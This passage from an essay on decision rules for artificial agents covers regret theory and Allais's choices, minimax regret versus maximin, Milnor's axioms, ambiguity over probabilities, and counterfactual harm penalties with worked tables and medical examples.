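where r is the chosen payoff minus the foregone one and λ sets how strongly regret counts. They give 0.003 as a value of λ that works. The added term can never exceed 1 when the agent has done better than the alternative, but it falls steeply when the agent has done worse. In the first choice there are two states.

| State | Probability | Score of the $4,000 gamble | Score of the certain $3,000 |
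|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble wins | 0.8 | 4,000 + 0.95 | 3,000 − 19.09 |
| Gamble loses | 0.2 | 0 − 8,102.08 | 3,000 + 1.00 |
| Expected score | | 1,580 | 2,985 |

The agent takes the certain $3,000, as most people do. In the second choice, separate draws decide the two lotteries, so there are four states.

| $4,000 lottery pays | $3,000 lottery pays | Probability | Score of the $4,000 lottery | Score of the $3,000 lottery |
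|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 0.05 | 4,000 + 0.95 | 3,000 − 19.09 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0.15 | 4,000 + 1.00 | 0 − 162,753.79 |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.20 | 0 − 8,102.08 | 3,000 + 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected score | | | −820 | −23,664 |

In the second choice, the agent takes the chance of $4,000. The largest gap in the first choice is $3,000, and it favours the certain payment. The largest gap in the second is $4,000, when the $4,000 lottery pays and the other pays nothing, and it favours the $4,000 lottery.

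The numbers in the second table are hard to take literally, because an agent that wins nothing and misses $4,000 counts this as a loss of about $163,000. A smaller λ helps only a little. Once λ falls below about 0.0023, the agent starts taking the gamble in the first choice, and at that value it still counts missing $4,000 as a loss of roughly $10,000.

The pattern doesn't require anything so extreme. *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2023) shows that for Allais's own choices Q must be super-additive, at least over some range, meaning that Q of a sum is greater than the sum of the Qs. Here, if utility is money, the first choice requires 0.2 × Q(3,000) > 0.8 × Q(1,000), and the second requires 0.05 × Q(1,000) + 0.15 × Q(4,000) > 0.2 × Q(3,000). Together they imply the same condition, Q(4,000) > Q(3,000) + Q(1,000). Every convex Q satisfies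 this, and so do some that are not convex everywhere.

### The explanation depends on separate draws

Suppose one draw from a hundred tickets decides both lotteries in the second choice. Tickets 1 to 20 pay $4,000 under one option, and tickets 1 to 25 pay $3,000 under the other. Each lottery offers the same chances as before, but no ticket now pays $4,000 under one option and nothing under the other. The agent compares 0.2 × Q(1,000) with 0.05 × Q(3,000). Each quantity is exactly a quarter of its counterpart in the first choice, so the agent takes the $3,000 option both times.

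The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Allais's choices also uses one ticket for both options. Regret theory, like expected utility, ignores tickets 35 to 100 because both options pay the same on them. The theory can explain why people switch in that version only if they think of the options as separate draws.

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan report that more people choose consistently between Allais's lotteries when experimenters lay them out in matching columns, so that the shared part is easy to see. They conclude that these people were not using regret theory, because their own model treats the lotteries as independent in both layouts. But people who read each column as a state would also choose consistently under regret theory, so the finding doesn't count against the theory unless we know how people understood the columns.

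### More than two actions

An agent can use Q to choose between two actions. With three, it could compare them in pairs, but the results may form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. It is therefore more useful to give each action a single score that takes all the available actions into account.

Walls, Howes and Lewis (2024), in *Regret Theory Predicts Decoy Effects in Risky and Multi-attribute Choice*, compute an option's regret or rejoicing against each alternative separately, then take the maximum, minimum or mean. They aim to predict what people do, including the attraction effect, in which people become more likely to choose an option when a slightly worse version of it (a decoy) is added. The model reproduces this effect in an earlier experiment with gambles. This supports it as a theory of human choice, but a designer may not want an agent that anyone can steer by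 adding a decoy.

In 1994 the economist John Quiggin proposed that adding an action to the menu must not change the agent's choice if another available action beats it in every state. Adding such an action can change the average, lowest or second-highest outcome in a state, but never the highest. An agent that satisfies Quiggin's condition must therefore measure its regret in each state only against the best available outcome.

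The earlier three-action table shows the difference. Suppose the agent scores each action by its expected utility minus 0.2 times its expected squared shortfall. The agent can average the squared shortfalls relative to each other action, or use only the shortfall relative to the best action. Action D yields −1 in both states, which is worse than any other action.

| Comparator | Menu | A | B | C | Choice |
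|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rival, averaged | A, B, C | 2.55 | 2.60 | 1.25 | B |
| Each rival, averaged | A, B, C, D | 3.03 | 2.90 | 2.00 | A |
| Best action | A, B, C | 1.50 | 1.70 | −0.10 | B |
| Best action | A, B, C, D | 1.50 | 1.70 | −0.10 | B |
| Best action | A, B | 3.60 | 2.60 | – | A |

When the agent averages over rivals, adding the useless action D changes its choice from B to A. None of the other actions ever falls short of D, so D adds a zero to each of their averages and makes regret matter less. D has no effect when the agent measures regret only against the best action in each state. But Quiggin's condition does not remove menu dependence altogether. In the last row, adding C to a menu of A and B changes the choice from A to B, although the agent never takes C. The condition allows this because C is the best action in state 2.

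### How researchers have measured Q

A designer who wants an agent to weigh regret as people do needs to know the shape of Q. Bleichrodt and colleagues found a way to measure it from people's choices alone. They first have to find money amounts that are equally spaced in utility, without knowing Q.

They asked for the amount x₁ at which a person is indifferent between two gambles. One pays x₁ with probability one third and €11 otherwise, and the other pays €20 with probability one third and €16 otherwise. At indifference, the advantage of x₁ over €20 offsets the advantage of €16 over €11. Next they replaced the €20 with x₁ and asked for the amount x₂ that restores indifference. The advantage of x₂ over x₁ offsets the same advantage of €16 over €11, so the two steps must be equal in utility whatever the shape of Q. Three more rounds brought the total to five equal steps. The average amounts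 were about €35, €48, €62, €77 and €93.

The second part compares one of these steps with gaps of other sizes. One gamble pays x₄ with probability p and €20 otherwise, and the other pays x₃ with probability p and z otherwise. When z makes a person indifferent between the gambles, p times Q of the step from x₃ to x₄ equals (1 − p) times Q of the gap between €20 and z. If Q of one step is set to 1, Q of that gap is p/(1 − p). Setting p to 1/4, 2/5, 3/5 and 3/4 therefore gives the gaps at which Q equals 1/3, 2/3, 3/2 and 3.

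The subjects were 55 students at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, who took part in individual sessions of about 55 minutes. Each received €15, and six also played one of their choices for real. The researchers excluded one student who didn't understand the tasks, and measured everyone else twice with different amounts and probabilities.

Q was convex in both measurements. If Q were linear, a difference that counts three times as much as a single step would be three times as large. In the average data, it was only 1.7 times as large in the first measurement and twice as large in the second. Power functions fitted to each person's answers had a median exponent of about 1.5 in both measurements, which means that doubling a difference makes it count nearly three times as much. Utility was almost linear on average, so most of these students' departure from expected value came from how they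 weighed differences, not how they valued money.

The moderate curvature in these estimates is enough to produce the pattern in Kahneman and Tversky's choices, if a curve measured with tens of euros also holds for thousands of dollars. With an exponent of 1.5 and payoffs in thousands of dollars, Q(1), Q(3) and Q(4) are 1, 5.2 and 8. In the first choice, the gamble's 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 is less than the certain payment's 0.2 × 5.2 = 1.04. In the second, the $4,000 lottery's 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 8 = 1.25 is more than the other lottery's 0.2 × 5.2 = 1.04.

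Chris Starmer and Sugden showed in 1993 that people give an event more weight when an experimenter splits it into two parts, and that this could account for almost all the earlier evidence for regret aversion. Bleichrodt and colleagues avoided the problem by using exactly two events in every question, with different payoffs under each.

They had more difficulty ruling out prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account in which people distort probabilities, because it also fit the results. To tell the theories apart, the researchers asked an extra question with a probability of one half, for which regret theory predicts that z will equal x₁. The averages were close, at €30.7 and €32.2 in the first measurement. But the researchers had already removed seven people whose answers to this question were too far from the prediction, along with a few others, so the agreement is weaker support for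 regret theory than it appears. With everyone included, the difference in the first measurement was significant on one test but not on another.

It would also be unwise to use the method to fit an agent to a particular person. Most people had a convex Q in both measurements, but the correlation between their exponents in the first and second was close to zero. The researchers attributed this to measurement error.

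*Regret theory and risk attitudes* (Somasundaram and Diecidue, 2018) reports a later experiment testing the prediction that regret-averse people seek risk when the chance of a gain is low and avoid it when the chance is high, as with the lottery ticket above. Most participants were again regret-averse, but the experiment did not find the attitudes to risk that regret theory predicts from this. A convex Q seems to be better at describing how people answer certain questions than at predicting how they will choose elsewhere.

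### Whether an agent without feelings should weigh regret

Loomes and Sugden presented regret theory as "an alternative theory of rational choice", not just as a description of behaviour. Sugden defends that claim by arguing that people feel regret and rejoicing, and that someone who foresees these feelings has as much reason to consider them as any other consequence of a choice. In his view, it isn't irrational to care how an outcome compares with what else might have happened.

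This is a good defence of a person who feels regret, but it does not carry over to an agent that feels nothing. In the second pair of lotteries, a regret-averse agent takes the chance of $4,000 if the lotteries are drawn separately, but the chance of $3,000 if a single draw settles both. The probability of each payoff is the same in both cases, so the change does not affect how much money anyone is likely to receive, only how the payoff will compare with the one the agent turned down. A person who sees both results may care about that comparison, but if nobody will feel anything about it, it is hard to say what the agent gains by considering it.

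An agent without feelings doesn't enjoy money or suffer from regret, but the designer, or whoever the agent works for, can use the money. To justify a convex Q, the designer has to point to someone who also benefits when regrets are smaller. In the first of Kahneman and Tversky's choices, the regret-averse agent gives up $200 on average each time it takes the certain payment. A curved Q can also lead to cycles of preference, which someone could exploit.

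The case for weighing regret is therefore strongest when an agent acts for a person, such as by managing savings or recommending medical treatment. Even then, the agent should count only the regret that the person will actually feel, which depends on whether she will find out what the other option would have yielded. The simple form of regret theory assumes that she will. People are also poor judges of how much regret they will feel. In 2004, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found that commuters expected to be more upset about narrowly missing a train than commuters who had just missed one actually were. An agent that learns Q from people's choices may copy this error and give up some of their money to prevent disappointment they would hardly have noticed.

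A designer can also count regret twice. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that studies that assume expected utility find too much curvature in people's utility for money, because part of people's attitude to risk belongs in Q. A designer who takes a utility function from such a study and adds a convex Q will build an agent that includes the same risk aversion in both u and Q. To avoid this, the designer has to estimate u and Q together from the same person's choices, or keep Q linear.

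## Limiting the worst regret when probabilities are unknown

Regret theory multiplies each comparison by the probability of a state, so a designer who doesn't know the probabilities cannot use it. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give an example from energy planning. By 2040, British homes may burn hydrogen for heat or use electric heat pumps. Which they use will depend on government policy, technology and public attitudes, and Anderson and Zachary see no reasonable way to assign a probability to either future.

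Savage's minimax regret rule doesn't use probabilities. The agent calculates each action's regret in every state, then chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest.

In the three-action table, the agent takes B because B's largest regret is 3, compared with 5 for A and 6 for C. As Chu and Halpern explain in *Great Expectations. Part II*, if an agent takes B, then learns the true state and gets to choose again, it can improve its outcome by at most 3.

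### The contrast with maximin

Under Wald's maximin rule, the agent takes the action whose lowest utility is highest. In *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, Puppe and Schlag (2006) give a pair of actions, here called F and G, on which the two rules disagree.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
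| G | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

A maximin agent takes G. It gives up 10 in state 2 to avoid losing 1 in state 1, and it would still take G if F yielded a million in state 2. A minimax-regret agent takes F because F's largest regret is 1, while G's is 10. If G yielded 19.5 in state 2 instead of 10, its largest regret would be 0.5 and this agent would take G.

The same thing happens when one scenario is a disaster whatever the agent does. A maximin agent picks the action that is least bad in the disaster, even if the actions hardly differ there and differ greatly in every other scenario. In the heating example, a hydrogen network would be expensive whatever power stations the planners build. Anderson and Zachary point out that this expense could decide which power stations a maximin planner chooses, even though the choice does not affect the expense. Regret removes any cost that all the actions share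 in a state.

They also tested both rules on random problems with three actions and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 with maximin and 0.329 with minimax regret. An agent that knew the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would average 0.325, only 0.004 less than the minimax-regret agent. The test favours minimax regret, though, because the rule ignores how likely the scenarios are, and here they were equally likely.

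Maximin is better justified when the agent faces an opponent who gains whatever the agent loses. Such an opponent wants the agent's utility to be low, regardless of what another action would have yielded. This justification does not apply to the weather or the energy market, which are not opponents of this kind.

### How an unchosen action changes the choice

Suppose C is not available. The highest utility in state 2 is then B's 4 instead of C's 7, which changes the regrets.

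| Menu | A's largest regret | B's largest regret | C's largest regret | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 3 | – | A |
| A, B, C | 5 | 3 | 6 | B |

Adding C makes the agent switch from A to B, even though it does not choose C. C raises the regret of both A and B by 3 in state 2. A's largest regret is in that state, so it rises from 2 to 5, while B's largest regret is in state 1 and stays at 3. An agent that averages regrets would not change its choice, because C adds the same amount to both averages.

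*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) describes a robot that has fallen down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The fall broke one cupcake if the stairs were ten feet high, and ten cupcakes if they were fifteen feet high. The client will tolerate one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or open the container and check.

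| Action | One broken | Ten broken | Largest regret | Largest regret with a fourth action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 14,999 |
| Fourth action | 20,000 | −20,000 | – | 20,000 |

With three available actions, the robot checks. When a fourth is added that doubles the stakes of continuing, the robot continues without checking. Whoever decides which actions are available can therefore influence the robot's choice by adding actions it will never take.

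### Whether to count a coin toss

An agent can also choose at random, taking A with probability p and C otherwise. Its expected regret is then 6(1 − p) in state 1, where A is best, and 5p in state 2, where C is best. These are equal when p is 6/11. The expected regret in either state is then 30/11, or about 2.73, which is less than B's worst-case regret of 3.

No other mixture of the three actions has a lower maximum. The proof treats the problem as a game against Nature, a method that Lim and Park (2026) describe in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*. Nature chooses the state probabilities to maximise the agent's expected regret. If it gives state 1 a probability of 5/11, A and C each have an expected regret of 30/11 and B has one of 3, so no mixture of them has an expected regret below 30/11. Statisticians call Nature's choice the least favourable prior.

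An expected-utility agent that believed these probabilities would be indifferent between A and C, and so willing to toss the coin. But the probabilities are not the minimax-regret agent's beliefs, and they depend on which actions are available. With only A and B available, the least favourable prior gives state 1 a probability of 0.4. Adding C raises this to about 0.45, even though C's availability is no evidence about which state is true.

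Whether a designer should average regret over the coin toss depends on what the limit on regret is for. The mixture's regret of 2.73 is an average over the two ways the coin can land. After the toss, the agent takes either A, with a possible regret of 5, or C, with a possible regret of 6, whereas B's regret is never above 3. If the aim is to limit how much one person could miss out on, the designer should treat the result of the toss as part of the state. The mixture's largest regret is then 6, so the agent takes B.

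In most other cases there is a strong reason to count the mixture. It is better than B in both states, with an expected utility of about 3.27 in state 1 and 4.27 in state 2, compared with 3 and 4 for B. No expected-utility agent would take B, whatever probabilities it used, because A has a higher expected utility than B when the probability of state 1 is above 0.4, and C has a higher one when that probability is below 0.5. A designer who measured utilities by preferences between gambles has already accepted that a coin toss is worth the average of its prizes, and so has little reason to object to this mixture.

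The agent must actually flip the coin, and the state must be independent of the result. An opponent who sees how the coin lands before choosing the state can still impose a regret of 5 or 6. Halpern and Leung exclude mixtures from the menu unless someone explicitly adds them, because an agent may find it difficult to randomise.

### Milnor's axioms and the condition that minimax regret weakens

The mathematician John Milnor compared several rules for choosing without probabilities in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a research memorandum that he published as a book chapter in 1954. He listed properties that a rule might have and worked out which combinations of them only one rule satisfies.

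Maximin and minimax regret share several properties. Under both, the agent ranks all the actions on a given menu without cycles, prefers an action that is better in every state, and ignores how the states are labelled. Its ranking also stays the same if the designer splits a state in two without changing any outcomes.

The simplest remedy for missing probabilities is to treat every state as equally likely, but this rule lacks that last property. In the three-action table, an agent that follows it takes A. If the designer splits state 2 into a weekday version and a weekend version with the same utilities, the three averages become 3.3, 3.7 and 4.7, and the agent takes C. A minimax-regret agent takes B with or without the split.

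The two rules differ over two kinds of independence. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding an action to the menu never changes how the agent ranks the others. The independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern requires that how the agent ranks two gambles never depends on a part they share.

A maximin agent satisfies the first but not the second. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the choice between F and G counts. If it does not count, the agent gets 30 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 whichever action it chose. Choosing F is now worth 15 and 10 in the two states, and choosing G is worth 15.5 and 5. The maximin agent switches from G to F because of a prize that is the same either way. The coin toss halves every regret, so the minimax-regret agent still chooses F.

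Puppe and Schlag show that, among rules with the properties maximin and minimax regret share, maximin is the only one that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives in full and a weak form of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, which applies only when the shared part is equally good in every state. Minimax regret is the only one that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom in full and a weak form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. In this weak form, adding an action must leave the ranking of the others unchanged if, in every state, some action already on the menu is at least as good as the new one. Different actions may meet this condition in different states, whereas Quiggin's condition applies only when a single action beats the new one in every state. The weak form does not apply to adding C, because C is the best action in state 2.

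Both results also require the states' ranges of possible utilities to overlap. Instead of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, Milnor's own derivation of minimax regret required that adding the same amount to every action's utility in one state leave the ranking unchanged. Puppe and Schlag think this condition has little intuitive appeal and follow the statistician Herman Chernoff in replacing it. But the hydrogen network seems a good reason to want the condition, because its cost should not affect the choice of power stations.

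One can also weaken the menu condition in the opposite direction, so that it covers only new actions that are never the worst in any state. This leads to a rule that measures each action's lead over the worst action in each state and picks the action whose smallest lead is largest. *Maximin Safety* (2015) defends the rule as about as reasonable as minimax regret. However, the rule has a serious weakness when there are only two actions. Unless one is at least as good as the other in every state, each is the worst in some state, so both have a smallest lead of zero and the agent is indifferent. For example, the agent is indifferent between F and G, and would be even if F yielded a million in state 2.

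### Chernoff's objection

Chernoff objected in 1954 that minimax regret violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review, gives a version of this condition from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz. If any of the actions an agent would choose from a large menu are also on a smaller menu drawn from it, the agent should choose exactly those actions from the smaller menu. The minimax-regret agent chooses B from A, B and C, so it should also choose B from A and B, but it chooses A. The review presents such failures as a convincing reason to reject the rule.

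*Econometrics For Decision Making* defends minimax regret with an argument from the economist Amartya Sen, who held that a rule should not be judged by whether it obeys an axiom of this kind in itself. On this view, the rule should be judged by whether breaking the axiom does any damage, and breaking it does not lead the agent to choose a dominated option.

This defence works only if the menu includes everything the agent can actually do. In the three-action table, neither A nor C dominates B, but the mixture of the two does. If the designer includes the mixture, the agent takes it. If the designer leaves it out even though the agent could toss a coin, the agent takes B and does worse in expectation in both states than it would with the mixture.

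Requiring full independence also has a drawback. Arrow and Hurwicz proved that, under some regularity assumptions, an agent that satisfies their condition and three others can consider only the best and worst outcomes of each action. An action that yields 10 in ninety-nine states and 0 in the hundredth then ranks equally with one that yields 0 in ninety-nine states and 10 in the hundredth. Minimax regret can produce the same tie if these are the only two actions and each yields 10 exactly where the other yields 0, because both then have a largest regret of 10. An agent that knows nothing about the probabilities may have no reason to count states, but most designers know something about them.

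### Using partial knowledge of the probabilities

A designer may know only that the probability of state 1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent can then find each action's largest expected regret across all distributions in that range and choose the action for which it is smallest. This rule is equivalent to minimax regret if the range includes every possible distribution, and to maximizing expected utility if it includes only one.

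| Probability of state 1 | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | B |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 3.5 | 3 | 4.2 | B |
| 0.45 to 0.7 | 2.75 | 3 | 4.2 | A |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | C |
| Exactly 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | A |

The entries under each action show its largest expected regret. The agent chooses B when the designer knows little about the probabilities, and switches to A or C once the designer can rule out the probabilities at which that action does badly.

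*Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) gives axioms for agents that combine regret with judgements of likelihood, with minimax regret as a special case. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) brings several such models into one framework and extends one of them to menus that include randomised actions. To move from minimax regret to a rule that uses a set of probability distributions, the designer drops the requirement that the agent treat the states as interchangeable.

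The agent's choice still depends on which actions are available. With a probability range of 0.3 to 0.7, the agent chooses A when only A and B are available, because A's largest expected regret is 1.4 and B's is 2.1, but it switches to B when C is added. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a similar case in which a player is indifferent between three moves until one becomes unavailable, and then prefers one of the remaining two. Stoye uses such reversals to identify ambiguity, the lack of a single probability distribution. This makes sense because an agent that averages regret over one distribution never shows them.

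Representing uncertainty as a set of distributions imposes a strict cutoff. If the lowest probability in the set is 0.3, the agent ignores a probability of 0.299 entirely. The agent can also fail to learn from evidence. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, consider a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. If the agent updates each distribution separately, every value in that range is still in the set after a hundred tosses, even if ninety of them landed heads.

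One remedy is to give each probability distribution a weight between 0 and 1 and multiply the expected regret under that distribution by its weight. After each observation, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability its distribution gave that observation, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.

Suppose a passer-by tells the delivery robot that the first 100 cupcakes are unbroken. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. If both hypotheses started with a weight of 1, the ten-broken hypothesis now has a weight of about 0.39. The largest weighted regret of continuing falls from 10,000 to about 3,900, which is less than the 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues. Without weights, it would still choose to check even after hearing that the first 990 were unbroken, because ten could still be broken.

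The robot's choice is much less sensitive to starting weights than to probabilities, which gives a designer a reason to choose weights even though they could choose probabilities instead. An expected-utility robot that thinks both heights equally likely checks, but checking beats the next-best action by only one unit of utility. If the robot raises the probability of either height to 0.51, it stops checking and either continues or goes back. A robot that uses weights keeps checking until one weight falls to about half the other.

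Weighting the possible distributions is most useful when the agent will see a lot of evidence from a source that stays the same, because the weights then concentrate on one distribution and the agent comes to maximise expected utility. The method is inappropriate if the source changes, for example if someone swaps a coin between tosses. An unweighted set of distributions suits an agent that knows some limits on the probabilities but will learn little before it chooses. Plain minimax regret is for a designer who cannot defend even those limits. Under any of these rules, an agent that makes a plan before seeing the evidence may want to change it afterwards.

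### Choosing the states and the utility scale

A designer who supplies no probabilities must still choose which states to list, and adding a single state can change which action the agent takes. Suppose the designer adds to the three-action table a third state in which A yields 6, B yields 0 and C yields 2. B's largest regret rises from 3 to 6 while A's stays at 5, so the agent switches from B to A, however unlikely the third state is. Anderson and Zachary found that when a planner has to set n quantities, such as how much of each kind of power station to build, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. They warn that planners may be replacing arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

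Even a rough limit on the probabilities helps. If the designer can say that the third state has a probability of at most 0.1, B's largest expected regret is only 3.3 and the agent chooses B again. Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners can do something similar by treating some scenarios as core and requiring each extreme scenario to be less likely than the core scenario it belongs to.

A maximin agent needs only a ranking of the outcomes, but a minimax-regret agent also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose the entries for F and G are amounts of money. If utility is proportional to money, the minimax-regret agent takes F, as before. If utility is the logarithm of one plus the amount, F's largest regret is 0.69 and G's is 0.65, so the agent takes G.

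The agent also compares shortfalls across states, so a unit of utility has to mean the same in each state. If the designer halves every utility in state 2 of the original three-action table, A's largest regret falls to 2.5 and the agent chooses A instead of B. An expected-utility agent could offset the change by doubling the weight it gives to state 2, but a minimax-regret agent has no probabilities to adjust.

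In an example from Puppe and Schlag, every result a firm can get in a recession is worse than every result it can get in a boom. No outcome in one state is then worth the same as an outcome in the other, so the value scales for the two states can't be aligned. They show that minimax regret is no longer the only rule that satisfies the axioms in such a case, since a rule that ignores either the recession or the boom entirely also satisfies them. A designer can avoid the problem if the agent has access to something that is worth the same in every state, such as insurance or an outside offer.

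## Comparing with a default action to avoid harm

Regret is a poor measure of harm because it compares an outcome with the best one the agent could have achieved. A shopkeeper who charges the usual price doesn't harm a customer, even though a discount would have left the customer better off. People usually say an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than some reference point, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. An agent meant to avoid harm therefore compares each outcome with the result of a default action, and gives more weight to falling short of that result than to exceeding it.

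### Counterfactual harm

The idea entered machine learning with Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, who offered what they describe as the first statistical definition of harm. They start from an account common in philosophy, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Because "without it" is vague, the designer names a default action, such as giving a placebo. The harm that action x does in state s is then

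max(0, u(default, s) − u(x, s))

where u is the utility of the person affected. The benefit is the amount by which x does better than the default, or zero if it does worse.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The default action is to give no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the rest.

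| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Lives the treatment saves | – | 30% | 40% |
| Deaths the treatment causes | – | 0% | 10% |

Treatment 1 saves only half of the patients it cures, because the other half would have recovered anyway. Half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have died anyway. (These figures assume that a treatment's effect does not depend on whether the patient would have recovered untreated.)

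An expected-utility agent that counts only survivors is indifferent between the treatments, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently favour treatment 1. An action's expected utility equals the default's expected utility plus the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. An expected-utility agent will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit.

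The definition also applies once the outcome is known. If survival is worth 1 and a patient dies after treatment 2, the expected harm is 0.5, the chance that the patient would have lived without the treatment. If a patient dies after treatment 1, the expected harm is zero.

### Penalising harm

To make an agent averse to harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from its utility. They call the result the harm-penalised utility:

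u(x, s) − w × harm(x, s)

The agent takes the action with the highest average score. If w is zero, the agent maximises expected utility. If w is positive, it accepts one more unit of expected harm only if that brings at least 1 + w more units of expected benefit. The doctor who gave each death caused twice the weight of each life saved was using a w of 1.

In population 2, the doctor's caution in withholding the drug leaves 50 of the 100 patients alive instead of 60. A patient who cared only about surviving, and did not know whether the drug would save her or kill her, would want to take it. *The Application Matters* (2026) notes that many writers have read "first, do no harm" as a demand for unequal weights of this kind, and that others have pointed out complications. Gelman and Mikhaeil give the example of a game of Russian roulette. The usual defence of unequal weights is that a doctor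 is responsible for the deaths she causes in a way that she is not for those she fails to prevent. This defence is about the doctor's role more than the patient's interests, so a designer who relies on it should be able to explain why patients would accept it.

The penalty also makes the choice depend heavily on the default. In the three-action table, the two states are equally likely. A yields 6 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, B yields 3 and 4, and C yields 0 and 7. With w = 1, the scores are as follows.

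| Default action | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | A |
| B | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | B |
| C | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | C |

When B is the default, A falls short of it by 2 in state 2, which is an expected shortfall of 1. A's score is therefore 4 − w, while B's stays at 3.5, so the agent chooses B over A once w exceeds 0.5. When C is the default, A's expected shortfall is 2.5, and the agent chooses C over A once w exceeds 0.2. When A is the default, the agent chooses A whatever w is. The probabilities and utilities are the same in all three rows, so the differences between rows come only from the default.

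The default influences the agent's choice because harm is measured against it, so the default itself causes no harm and its score is its full expected utility. To score higher, another action's expected utility must exceed the default's by more than w, the weight on harm, times that action's expected harm. This guarantees that the agent never takes an action with lower expected utility than the default. The guarantee is of little use if the default is bad, and a large w can then keep the agent from choosing a better action that has some expected harm.

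### Why scoring outcomes is not enough

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent cannot avoid harm reliably if its score depends only on its action, the circumstances and the actual outcome. They call such a score a factual objective, and every standard utility is one. They call an action strictly harmful if another available action has at least as high an expected utility and causes less expected harm. For every factual objective, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that an agent maximising the objective may take a strictly harmful action, even if it retrains after the change. The theorem requires a default action and two others, and the best outcome of each of the three must be better than the worst outcome of either of the other two.

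The two treatments show why this happens. Suppose a designer learns that treatment 2 kills patients, and so gives the agent a lower score for a death after treatment 2 than after treatment 1. The agent now picks treatment 1, as the designer intended. Then the drugs change so that treatment 1 cures 80 per cent of patients and kills the rest, while treatment 2 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest. Both still have a survival rate of 80 per cent, so the agent keeps picking treatment 1 however long it retrains, even though treatment 1 is now the one that kills patients.

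An agent that maximises harm-penalised utility never takes a strictly harmful action if w is positive, because the less harmful action would score higher. But the agent has to know how each action would affect the same patient. In the example, the change leaves every survival rate the same, so the agent could not learn from outcome data that it should switch. The theorem shows that factual objectives can fail after some change, but it does not show that such a change is likely or that an agent can learn enough to do better.

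A factual objective can make an agent avoid risk, but Richens and colleagues give an example in which this does not work as a way to avoid harm. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. An assistant that penalises variance multiplies the investment if its aversion to variance is low and cancels it if its aversion is high. It never makes the trade, because an extra $10 does not reduce the variance. A harm-averse assistant, whose default is to leave the investment alone, multiplies it by 20 if w is below about 12 and otherwise makes the trade. It never cancels the investment, because it does not treat the ordinary risk of the market as harm that it has caused.

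### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the penalty on a model of aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia. The model, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials, predicts how much a daily dose reduces the severity of a patient's symptoms. The default was a dose of zero, so the drug counts as harming a patient if it leaves their symptoms worse than they would have been without it.

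The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 milligrams a day. With a w of 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. Richens and colleagues think such a large weight is appropriate in medicine, where doctors expect the benefits of a treatment to far exceed its harms. Lowering the dose enough to halve the expected harm reduced the average improvement by only 0.2 per cent, and removing 90 per cent of the harm reduced it by 2 per cent. The harm falls much faster than the improvement because the improvement hardly changes with the dose near its peak, while the harm is still rising steeply.

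No patient received these doses as part of the experiment, and the utility counts only symptoms, not side effects. The harm figures also depend on the model's structure. No trial can show how one patient would have done on two different doses, so the model assumes that each patient has a single set of response parameters that applies at every dose. The experiment is good evidence that a harm penalty can reduce benefit only slightly when the benefit curve is flat, but weak evidence of how much harm a clinic would avoid.

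Later work has applied the definition to other kinds of system. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) covers software that narrows down the possible answers for a human expert, such as a doctor making a diagnosis. The default is the expert deciding alone, so the software does harm only if the expert would have been right without it. The user sets a limit on the average harm instead of choosing a weight, and the method looks for settings that stay below that limit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that someone observing an agent's behaviour can derive bounds on how much harm the agent itself expects a decision to cause, compared with a default.

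### Choosing the default

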